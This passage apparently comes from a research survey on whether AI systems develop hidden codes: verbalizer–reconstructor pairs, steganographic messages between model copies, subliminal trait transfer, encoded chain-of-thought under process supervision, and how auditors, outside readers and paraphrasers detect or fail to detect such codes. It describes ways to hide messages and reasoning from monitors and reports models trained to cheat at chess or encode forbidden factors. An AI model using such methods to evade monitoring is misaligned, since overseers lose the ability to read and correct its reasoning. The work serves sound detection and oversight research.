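| Change to the explanation | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
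| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | 1.78° |
| Explanation of another conversation | 23.86° |

A false claim in familiar words worsened the reconstruction far less than a true one in new words. The original explanation led to a better reconstruction than the falsified one in only 60.2% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points. It led to a better reconstruction than an explanation of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. The 60.2% figure may understate how sensitive the reconstructor is to truth, because Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true, and some of the claims were probably false before they were altered.

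These small angles also mean that a code would have to be spread over many claims. If changing one claim hardly moves the reconstruction, the choice of a single king's name gives the receiver very little information. It took about 62 changed tokens to move the reconstruction by 22°, its typical angle from the true activation.

Šekrst and Geld base a general objection on the same weakness. They imagine an explanation that describes an activation as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If the second part were replaced with a false account of the model's purpose, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction. A good score therefore shows that the text is enough to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly.

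They prefer to test a description by changing the activation and observing what the model does, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with a rhyming couplet. According to the explanation, the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then used the rhyme from the mouse version instead. The reconstructor had evidently used the word in roughly its ordinary sense. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that a word can pick out the right activation without correctly describing its role.

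### Readers that did not train with the verbalizer

Rewriting tests all rely on the original reconstructor. A reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer would give a more direct answer.

Anurin's study, again as Denamganaï summarises it, comes closest to this. It found that one model's reconstructor could still use explanations from another model's verbalizer, though the loss in performance equalled roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. If the Gemma pair lost that much, its score would fall from 0.71 to between 0.51 and 0.64, still above the 0.38 it had after the supervised start. So a substantial part of the gain from joint training seems to remain when the verbalizer and reconstructor come from different pairs.

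The lost part may include a private code, but not all of it can be counted as one, because two models can also encode different things about the same text. The surviving part isn't necessarily ordinary English either. The released pairs share a training recipe, so they may have developed similar codes, just as Hanabi agents that differed only in their random seeds often developed compatible conventions without any contact.

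A cleaner test would compare how well two reconstructors score on the verbalizer's final explanations. The first would be the reconstructor as it was after the supervised start, when it had learned only from Claude's summaries. The second would be a fresh reconstructor trained on the final explanations with the verbalizer frozen. The difference between their scores would show how much information depends on having learned this verbalizer's habits. No published study seems to have done this. Chalnev proposed replacing the reconstructor with a different kind of model, but did not try it. The reason was a separate problem, which is that a reconstructor copied from the original model makes it easy for the verbalizer to score well by guessing the text that led to the activation.

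Other work has at least shown that the English explanations openly convey a lot. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without using it. They then applied the released verbalizers, with no further training, to activations from prompts that contained none of these words. The explanations named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's secret word at 2.8% at most. The prompts were identical for the three copies of each model, so the verbalizers must have got the word from the activations.

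Bazzani and Mossing found a similar result with facts that a model doesn't readily report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a writer's age group, native language or historical period from the explanations than from the writer's own text. In a test by Anthropic, an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to that model's training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% with other tools.

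Chalnev's results are less encouraging. The reconstructor could pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev notes that accurate retrieval mostly confirms that the round trip from activation to description and back works. The descriptions often kept the structure of a scene but changed its contents. In one example, Alice gave apples to Bob, but the description had Sarah giving away marbles. For sums with two-digit answers, a simple classifier could read the answer's first digit from the activation every time, while the descriptions got it right only 52% of the time.

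### Longer training and quoted text

The quality of the writing fell steadily during Anthropic's training runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues weren't surprised, because nothing rewarded good prose. They think enough optimisation would probably produce a hidden code, though they have not observed one in their runs. Some of the decline seems avoidable. Their reward used the logarithm of the reconstruction error, and in informal experiments without the logarithm, the writing was much better for the same fraction of variance explained, but training was slower.

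Explanations can become less useful as their style worsens. Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on several audit tasks over 500 steps. Their work is only partly independent, because Mossing also helped build the original system. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became less informative about how the model had solved a maths problem and when a piece of prose was written, even as reconstruction improved. One possible reason is that details more useful to the reconstructor replaced details useful to an auditor.

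They also tried rewarding the verbalizer for true claims and penalising it for false ones, with another language model as the judge. Using this reward throughout training reduced false claims but made the explanations vague. Using it only for 50 extra steps at the end made claims much more accurate, with only a slight increase in vagueness. Like the picture reward for the translators, this reward relies on a reader that doesn't share the pair's conventions. It should leave less room for a code made of false claims, although the verbalizer can still encode information through its choice of true ones.

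A verbalizer can also get a good score by quoting the input text word for word. Anthropic's verbalizers sometimes do this, but they can't reproduce a whole context because their explanations are shorter than the texts they train on. Bazzani and Mossing built a version whose verbalizer receives the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its explanations contained a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor they trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full system.

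A quotation from the text the model processed passes every test of readability, but a person who reads it learns only what the text was. The reconstructor began as a copy of that model, so it can largely work out the activation from the same words.

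## When sender and receiver are copies of one language model

The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of one model and then train together, so their success can't show how much the shared starting weights and the joint training each contribute. Two copies of an ordinary language model share every weight but have never trained together. If shared weights are enough without joint training, one copy should be able to write a text containing a message that only another copy can read.

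### Hidden phrases in everyday answers

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models, Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash, on passing hidden phrases to copies of themselves. Each model received an everyday request, a private phrase of one to four words and a rule for encoding the phrase. It had to write an answer that looked normal but encoded the phrase. Another copy of the same model then had to work out the phrase from the request, the answer and the rule. The team collected 7,200 answers, 400 for each model under each of six rules.

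Some of the rules specify the whole code, such as the one that spells out the phrase in the first letters of successive sentences. Others leave part of the code open. The binary rule, for example, turns each letter into eight zeros and ones but doesn't specify how these should appear in the answer. None of Gemini's 400 answers under this rule contained a string of binary digits, yet the second copy recovered the phrase from 331 of them.

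In 158 answers, the team found the phrase in the lengths of the words. An even number of letters stood for 0 and an odd number for 1. One answer began "That old union was soon made the first". Those words have 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters, which gives 01110011, the standard code for "s", the first letter of the hidden phrase "serene lakes". Nobody had told either copy to count letters. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the team found no matches when they searched 1,500 answers for the wrong phrase, using this pattern and five others.

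All three models then tried to read the same 158 answers, of which Gemini had written 153 and GPT five. Claude recovered one phrase, GPT 19 and Gemini 157, so Gemini read at least four of GPT's answers. Greater decoding skill can explain those four, whereas a convention shared only by copies of Gemini could explain only its success with its own answers.

Other results also point to skill. The team took 72 of Gemini's answers, twelve for each of six unstated patterns, and gave the other two models instructions for extracting the hidden symbols. Claude's recoveries rose from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. The instructions included where the hidden passage began and ended, which the team had worked out using the phrase it already knew. The experiment therefore tested whether the models could apply the convention once given it, not whether they could discover it.

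Even with this help, neither model could list the correct zeros and ones for any of the twelve word-length answers. When the team supplied the digits, GPT turned all twelve into the right phrases and Claude got eleven right. A reader that can't reliably count letters will fail on this code even if it shares the writer's convention.

Identical weights do not guarantee that two copies of a model understand each other. The six unstated patterns also appeared in 23 of Claude's answers and eight of GPT's, but a second copy of Claude recovered only seven of the 23 phrases, and a second copy of GPT only four of the eight. Gemini's second copy recovered 636 of 675. When the writer followed the stated rule literally, a second copy read the answers about as well as a different model did. Of 45 such answers by Claude, GPT read 43 and the second copy of Claude read 41. Of 27 by GPT, Claude read 26 and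 the second copy of GPT read all 27.

Shared weights may still have helped Gemini's copies fill the gap in the rule the same way. Testing this would require two models that are equally good at extracting a range of patterns. Each model would choose a pattern without announcing it, and researchers would compare how well each model read texts written by its own copy and texts written by the other model.

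The recovery scores also overstate how much information the texts carried. Tailor and colleagues edited some of Gemini's answers to change one letter of the hidden phrase. Gemini gave the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the edited one in only four. For example, it read "meeia molds us" as "media molds us". When the team replaced the whole phrase, Gemini followed the change in 48 of 49 cases, so it was evidently using the code and then correcting the result towards something plausible. The French translators' receiver similarly added a table that wasn't in its message.

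The word-length code made the prose worse. A language-model monitor that knew neither the phrase nor the rule gave Gemini's word-length answers higher suspicion scores than ordinary answers in about 98% of comparisons. The models were also following explicit instructions to hide something, so the experiment provides evidence about what copies can do but little about what they do unprompted.

### A preference that passes through numbers

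In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described how a model can pass a trait to its copy without any instruction to hide it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the standard experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues short lists of numbers. Software discards every reply that contains anything besides numbers. A student, initially the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

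This is sequential training, with the teacher as the sender, the lists as the message and the student as the receiver. The student acquires the preference through training on thousands of lists, each of which shifts its weights a little. It doesn't decode any particular list the way Gemini decoded "serene lakes".

How strongly the student picks up the teacher's preference depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named the cat 87% of the time when they trained only a very small adapter (a set of extra weights added to a frozen model), but 3% of the time when they trained all the weights.

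In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded from similar results that the effect is fragile. They found that transfer peaked at a medium size of LoRA, the usual type of adapter. Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the smallest adapters transferred most, and full training needed far more data. Nief and colleagues also found that one of their students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the general instructions at the start of the conversation matched those used in training, but in 12.9% without these instructions, not far above the original model's 8.9%. This finding doesn't depend on the dispute about adapter size.

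The method can transmit more than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on number lists that contained no names or French, its student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. They also steered a teacher towards cheating at computer chess. Its student attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without that steering. Each teacher and its student shared a base model, and the students always showed the behaviour less often than their teachers.

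### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about why this happens. As Kitkana and Arora (2026) summarise it in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, a student that starts close enough to its teacher will acquire the teacher's trait, assuming a single step of gradient descent. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) work through the algebra for an image classifier in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*.

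Let L be a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small step of size a to reduce L:

teacher's shift: Δ = −a∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of L. The shift also changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, such as lists of numbers, by about JΔ. Here J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. The student then takes a step of size b to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's on those inputs:

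student's shift: bJᵀJΔ

Multiplying this by the gradient of L gives the effect on the student's own trait loss:

change in L ≈ −(b/a) × ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative. To a first approximation, the student's trait loss therefore can't rise, and it falls whenever the teacher's step changed the teacher's outputs on the unrelated inputs. If the student starts from different weights, the square becomes a product of two different quantities, so the trait can get stronger or weaker.

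An invented model with two weights, p and q, shows the same thing. Its liking for owls equals p, and the numbers it writes depend on p + 2q. Training raises the teacher's p by 0.1, so its numbers go up by 0.1. A student copy that learns to match them by gradient descent raises p by 0.02 and q by 0.04, so it picks up a fifth of the teacher's added liking for owls from numbers alone. If the student were instead a different model whose numbers depended on −p + 2q, matching the same increase would lower its p by 0.02, and it would like owls less than before.

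The theorem doesn't cover real training, which takes thousands of steps. Kitkana and Arora tested whether the explanation still holds there. They used a small classifier with one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the first ten outputs. The student started from the same weights and trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student then named an average of 55% of real digits correctly, although it had never trained on a digit.

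The steps that improved the match were almost at right angles to the steps that would have improved digit recognition. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, they averaged 0.0075, but the value was above 0 on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this slight agreement from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the theorem's mechanism, though only in a very small network.

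In language models, the shared start seems to matter because both models represent things in the same way. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's activations. The student learned a similar vector, and undoing the change in that direction removed more than half of the new behaviour. A vector built for one model, OLMo, made the numbers written by another, Qwen, harder to predict. Training on such numbers would therefore not push a student from a different model family towards the vector.

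So the teacher and student share a convention that they inherited from the model both were copied from. This corresponds to the two toy pairs that start with the same small gain and nudge. Unlike joint training, this process doesn't reward the teacher for leaking more.

### Transfer between different models

The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) asked which similarities between models matter for such transfer. They used small Pythia language models that have the same design and training text. Some also share their random starting weights or the order of their training text.

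The table shows results for number lists. For each condition, it gives the share of students that named the teacher's animal with higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain in that probability among those students.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
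| Text order, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared start, but it is then usually tiny. The advantage of shared starting weights over shared text order fits the theorem, but it didn't appear in a second model family, OLMo. The median gain there was 9.6 points for the same model, 3.4 for models that shared only their training text and 2.1 for those that shared only their starting weights. Tang and colleagues add that the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

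Cross-model transfer may occur partly because the signal can be quite crude. The team counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Anyone could notice by counting that some numbers are too common, but the counts wouldn't show that those numbers stand for a bear or a dog. As *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out, even someone who correctly traced a behaviour to such data might not understand the connection.

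Other apparent cases of cross-model transfer involve information that isn't really hidden. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's model. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names. When the team repeated a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, this time without the names, almost nothing passed from the smaller Pythia model they tested to the larger one, though some transfer remained within the same model.

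A similar doubt applies to phantom transfer, in which a teacher answers ordinary requests in prose and students from other model families pick up its preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces of the preference in the text, and people and language models could often identify them by reading. If an outside reader can find the preference in the words, it is part of their overt meaning.

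### Reasoning as a note to oneself

When a language model reasons in writing before it answers, the same weights are both sender and receiver, so the text needs to make sense only to the model that wrote it.

Reinforcement learning on the answer trains both roles at once. Let x be the question, z the reasoning and y the answer. The probability of writing the whole text is P(z | x) × P(y | x, z). In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a reward r changes the weights in proportion to

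r × [∇ log P(z | x) + ∇ log P(y | x, z)]

The first term trains the writer by making rewarded reasoning more probable, and the second trains the reader by making the rewarded answer more probable after that reasoning. Every update trains the reader on the writer's text, so the two are trained jointly within one network, unlike Tailor and colleagues' copies, which never trained on each other's texts.

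Rewarding correct answers encourages the model to pass along useful information, and a page of reasoning has plenty of room for it. But the reward doesn't favour hiding a step over writing it plainly. The model can also read and write English when training starts, so it already has a convention that works. A hidden code becomes worthwhile mainly when training penalises the plain version or when the code saves effort.

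Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) studied such a penalty in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. Process supervision means rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself as well as the answer. They report three demonstrations in which the penalty led models to encode their reasoning instead of abandoning it. The models could also encode strings that had never come up in training, so they had learned a general method and not just a list of substitutes. Penalising undesirable reasoning can therefore hide it without stopping the model from using it.

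How hard this is to learn depends on what the hidden text has to do. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) compares three tasks for the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. All three involve tracking a value of 0 or 1 through five steps. In the first, the model writes its reasoning in a code that it doesn't need to disguise. In the second, it hides a message in the formatting of its answer to a maths problem. In the third, it has to do its reasoning in hidden text of that kind.

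With reinforcement learning, the model mastered the openly coded reasoning almost at once and the hidden message within about a hundred steps. The hidden reasoning was still only 69% accurate after 760 steps. The model got the first value right, but from the third onwards it did little better than guessing. The same monitor checked the hidden messages, so the need to avoid suspicion can't explain the difference. Probably the model could work out a value or two without writing anything down, but couldn't use its hidden text to work out the rest.

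Letting the model design its own code didn't help, although the paper reports another setting in which the model did learn to reason this way. The result still counts against the idea that shared weights and joint training are enough to produce a working code. The writer and reader were the same network and the training prompt gave them a code, but for hundreds of steps they failed to make it work.

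### Unreadable reasoning and coded reasoning

Reasoning that people find hard to follow isn't proof of a code, though it is often the first sign of trouble, because text can be hard to read without carrying hidden information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning mixes English and Chinese, but someone who knows both languages could follow it. A model might also drop grammar and abbreviate, as people do in notes to themselves. Or it might produce passages that have no effect on the answer, because a reward for correct answers gives it little reason to remove them.

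Readable text also doesn't show that a code is absent, because how strange a text looks and how much hidden information it carries are separate measurements. In the experiment with hidden reasoning, the covering text became as inconspicuous as it could be while the hidden part still didn't work. Gemini's word-length answers looked odd, but another copy could decode them almost perfectly.

Evidence of a code has to come from how a reader uses the text. One test is to paraphrase the reasoning and check whether the answers get worse. Another, as with the reconstructor, would be to give the finished reasoning to the model as it was before reinforcement learning and see how often it reaches the same answers. If this earlier version does as well as the trained reader, the text probably contains no new code.

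If the earlier version does worse, the result is harder to interpret, since reinforcement learning may have made the later version better at using reasoning of any kind. Researchers could check this by giving both versions reasoning written by people for the same problems. A gap that appears only with the model's own reasoning would be evidence of a convention. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake a difference in skill for a private language, as they could with the 158 word-length answers.

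## What an independent audit can detect

An audit for hidden codes can use an eavesdropper, an outside reader or a rewriting test, and each measures something different.

An eavesdropper trains on the sender's actual messages, as Abadi and Andersen's retrained Eves did and as the evaluators in ROAR do. Its accuracy shows whether the information is present in a form that a network can learn to extract. But high accuracy doesn't show that the information is hidden, because an eavesdropper would do just as well if the sender stated it in plain words.

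An outside reader, such as EVAL-X, has never trained on the sender's messages, so its accuracy shows how much information their overt meaning conveys. A low score may mean that the information is hidden or that it is absent.

A rewriting test can show that the real receiver depends on the form of the message, whereas an eavesdropper may find information that no receiver uses. But the rewriting test misses any code carried by the choice of claims, so the verbalizer's resistance to paraphrase didn't rule out a hidden code.

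### A gap of 35 points

Suppose a network writes short descriptions of used cars, half of which have crashed, and an auditor wants to know whether the descriptions reveal which ones. An eavesdropper tells crashed cars from the others with 95% accuracy, and an outside reader does so with 60% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

Together, the eavesdropper's and outside reader's results show that the descriptions contain information about crashes and that the outside reader misses most of it. Both results are needed, because the eavesdropper would also succeed if the descriptions openly mentioned each crash, and the outside reader would also do poorly if the descriptions contained almost no information about crashes.

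The cause could be a hidden code. For example, the sender might describe the upholstery before the mileage whenever a car has crashed. Or the outside reader might know too little about cars to understand details that any mechanic would, such as a resprayed wing and a mismatched bumper.

To check whether the outside reader knows enough about cars, the auditor can test it on descriptions by human sellers, chosen so that a mechanic can work out which cars have crashed. If it gets 93% of these right but only 60% of the network's, a lack of knowledge about cars doesn't explain the gap. If it gets about 60% of both, it is too weak to use. The fairest outside reader has the same design and number of training examples as the eavesdropper, but all of its examples come from human sellers.

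The auditor can also try stronger readers. If a mechanic who has never studied this sender's descriptions reaches 90%, most of the gap arose because the first reader was weak. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing readers of different ability, and treats a gap that persists with capable readers as stronger evidence of a code.

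Even a capable reader can do badly because the style is unfamiliar. Anwar and colleagues trained a language model to summarise loan applications and then accept or reject applicants from the summaries alone. Nationality determined the correct decision, and the model learned to put headings in capitals for English applicants and in lower case for Welsh ones. It then made the right decision every time, although the applicants' finances alone allow only about 70% accuracy.

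Their outside reader, trained on 1,500 summaries without the code, got 68.2% of ordinary summaries right but only 47.8% of the coded ones. The coded summaries were longer and more hedged than those in its training set, and the reader tended to accept everyone. When the team had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy on the coded summaries rose to 65.2%. So about 17 points of the 52-point gap came from the reader's trouble with the style, and about 35 remained.

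### Information that a given reader can use

Mutual information, the measure behind leakage in the concept models, can't express the difference between these readers because it assumes unlimited computing power. An enemy's encrypted messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the originals, since unlimited computation could decrypt them. In practice, someone who intercepts them may learn nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a class of readers V. For a message Z and a fact Y,

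usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Surprise is −log₂ of the probability the reader gave to the true answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any reader in V can achieve without the message, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest with it. If V contains every possible reader, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

In the car example, a reader without the description has 1 bit of uncertainty. An eavesdropper that is 95% confident in each guess and right 95% of the time has an average surprise of 0.29 bits, so it extracts 0.71 bits. An outside reader that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time extracts 0.03 bits.

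Processing a message can increase its usable information, but not its mutual information. For example, decrypting a text makes it useful to readers with limited computing power, but adds nothing for a reader with unlimited computing power. Similarly, the loan reader did better after rewriting the summaries, even though this added no facts about the applicants.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate for complex data, but Xu and colleagues proved that usable information can be estimated from samples with a known margin of error if the class of readers isn't too complex. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what a message adds to what the reader already has. The conditional version matters when the reader also has the question, because the reader may be able to guess the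 answer without the message.

### Comparing decisions instead of texts

Traditional methods look for hidden messages by comparing suspect texts with innocent ones. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is circular for a language model's reasoning, because collecting innocent examples requires knowing which ones contain a code. They compare readers' decisions instead. They generalise usable information from surprise to any measure of success, such as accuracy, and define

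steganographic gap = receiver's gain from the message − outside reader's gain from the message

Each gain is the improvement over the same reader's performance without the message. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which is the share of the receiver's benefit that the outside reader can't get. If the real receiver were also right about 95% of the cars, the gains would be 45 points for the receiver and 10 for the outside reader, so the gap would be 35 points and the normalised gap 0.78.

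To test the measure, they trained small language models to track a coin through a series of flips. One model reasoned in plain words. Another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. When each model read its own reasoning, the normalised gap was about zero. When the plain model read the third model's reasoning, the gap was 0.92. The gap was 0.70 when the plain model read the Sun-and-Moon model's reasoning, but only 0.29 when the Sun-and-Moon model read the third model's. The reader lacked two code words in both of these last cases, so counting unknown words is a poor substitute for testing a reader.

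The measure also separates codes that only the receiver can use from those that anyone can. In another loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write negative summaries of English applicants and positive summaries of Welsh ones without mentioning nationality. An untrained copy of the model predicted the decision from these summaries 88% of the time, as often as the trained model did. The audit therefore found no hidden code, even though the summaries led to decisions based on nationality. Neither model could identify an applicant's nationality from the summary, so a reader could predict the decision without learning that nationality was the reason for it.

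Farquhar and colleagues ran the original version of this experiment. Anwar and colleagues add that, with longer training, the model in that version moved from a tone anyone could read to a private scheme that gave it an advantage over an untrained model. An audit early in training would have missed the private scheme.

The result also depends on what the auditor asks. Anwar and colleagues used a simple letter cipher to disguise the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers alone. An outside reader could still get the answer to the problem from the numbers, so the gap for that question was close to zero. When the question was whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation, the gap rose sharply as they disguised more words.

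For any finite list of audit questions, some message can provably show no gap on any of them and still contain hidden information about something else. Adding questions can only shrink the set of hidden messages that pass. Information may also become useful only in circumstances that the audit didn't reproduce, or after the audit ends.

A weak outside reader can make this measure show a gap where no code exists. It can also hide a real code, because it may gain more from the plain part of a message than a strong receiver that needs little help. Anwar and colleagues found negative gaps of this kind when they used a smaller model as the outside reader and disguised only a little of the text. A receiver that deliberately underperforms would also reduce the gap. An eavesdropper avoids this last problem because it measures what the message contains without relying on the receiver's performance.

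### How much paraphrasing removes

Paraphrasing can be a defence as well as a test, if another model rewrites every message before the receiver gets it. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. Some of the tested codes could carry several bits per answer without noticeably harming the answer's quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the codes that harmed the answers most got more than 1 bit through.

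Whether 3 bits per kilobyte is low enough depends on what the bits are for. One bit is enough to convey whether to approve a loan. At 3 bits per kilobyte, 100 kilobytes of reasoning could carry 300 bits, enough for a short sentence in standard text encoding.

Paraphrasing messages to remove hidden codes can also make answers worse. Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The answers lost little accuracy on maths problems, but their performance on general requests fell by 8%.

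Anwar and colleagues found that paraphrasing gave weaker protection when they tested six codes for nationality in loan summaries. They compared a mild paraphraser, adapted from Roger's later work at Anthropic, with an aggressive one told to disrupt every possible hiding place while keeping the meaning. Before paraphrasing, the receiver made every decision correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

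| What differs between English and Welsh applicants | Receiver, mild paraphrase | Receiver, aggressive paraphrase | Outside reader, original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100 | 61 | 48 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96 | 74 | 66 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84 | 38 | 73 |
| Active or passive sentences | 50 | 52 | 74 |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100 | 95 | 52 |
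| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100 | 100 | 72 |

The mild paraphraser reliably removed only one code. The aggressive one did much better against codes in formatting and wording, but it hardly affected the two codes in the content, because a paraphraser that preserves the meaning has to preserve any code that is part of it.

The outside reader did at least 26 points worse than the receiver on all six codes, so it exposed every one. The size of the gap is less reliable. In the last row, the outside reader gained little from a favourable or unfavourable slant, although the untrained model in the other loan experiment made good use of tone. Perhaps training on ordinary summaries taught this reader to focus on the finances.

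Aggressive paraphrasing also changed facts. According to a language-model judge, it damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for mild paraphrasing. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. An outside reader's accuracy on rejected applicants fell from 67% to 59% after aggressive paraphrasing of summaries that had never contained a code. So paraphrasing can worsen results by changing facts, even when there is no code to remove.

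One existing test for hidden codes is hard to interpret. Anwar and colleagues describe how Anthropic checks reasoning models by training one copy of the original model on their reasoning and another on a paraphrase of it. If both copies do equally well, the reasoning models seem not to have needed a code, but a code may have survived the paraphrase and both copies could have learned it. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have damaged the reasoning rather than removed a code.

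The six codes show that paraphrasing can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it would, because the team taught the model each code directly. A code that develops during ordinary training might be less regular and easier to disrupt.

### When no efficient auditor can tell

Better detectors can't solve every case. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009) proved that, under certain assumptions, two parties can use a key to communicate secretly in messages that no efficient auditor can distinguish from innocent ones. An auditor is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Such an auditor's advantage over guessing becomes negligible as the key gets longer.

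The auditor in the theorem reads the messages but doesn't change them. It may know the method, the distribution of innocent messages and everything the sender has sent before, and it may even choose the secret text. Apart from whether a message contains a secret, the only thing it doesn't know is a random key that the sender and receiver share. The theorem also assumes that the sender can produce innocent messages on demand, that these are unpredictable enough to hide a secret, and that the sender and receiver both know the history of their communication. Finally, it assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most cryptographers believe they do.

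The proof covers auditors with limited computing power. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) gives a method for hiding a single message from an auditor with unlimited computing power, provided the two parties share a sufficiently long key. Hiding a message from such an auditor is impossible without a shared secret. *Public-Key Steganography* shows that the parties don't need a shared secret if the auditor has limited computing power and standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

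Language models meet some of these conditions easily. They write by drawing each word from a probability distribution, so they can produce innocent messages on demand. Their text is usually unpredictable enough too, though Pang and Bai (2026) note in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* that there is often little choice about the next word in large models. In Pang and Bai's version of the theorem, the auditor has the model and all its public settings, and lacks only the key.

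Of the conditions, ordinary training is least likely to meet the need for a secret key. Two copies of a model share billions of weights, but the weights are secret only from people who don't have them. A developer's own auditor can run the receiver and use anything in its weights that works as a key. An outside auditor who has only the messages is in a much weaker position.

Training would also have to discover the method. Abadi and Andersen rewarded secrecy directly and gave their networks a key, yet the retrained Eves still recovered part of the messages. Ciphers are also hard to learn by gradient descent, because a half-learned cipher may convey nothing to the receiver and so bring no reward. Pang and Bai's method needs the sender and receiver to have the same full probability distribution for every word. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026)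 lists small differences in computation and in how software splits text into tokens among the practical obstacles. A code that meets the theorem's conditions is therefore much more likely to come from a deliberate designer than from ordinary joint training.

The theorem also concerns auditors that examine only messages. If the secret helps the receiver answer a question the auditor asks, the receiver's decisions can reveal it even when the text is innocuous. Anwar and colleagues show that a perfectly secure message can still produce a positive steganographic gap.

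### Keeping the auditor independent

An outside reader needs training data that excludes the sender's messages. This is hard to ensure for language models, because people publish the models' outputs online and use them to train other models. A reader that has learned a sender's patterns from these outputs would classify a code as plain English.

The auditor should also have different weights and come from a different model family. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, then asked other models to recover a secret from it. The gaps were smaller with readers based on GPT-4.1 than with readers based on GPT-5. The team suggests that the related models could partly decode the cipher, or that stricter safeguards held the newer ones back. If the first explanation is right, an audit by a related model would understate how much people were missing. An eavesdropper,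 however, benefits from being related to the sender, because its job is to extract whatever it can.

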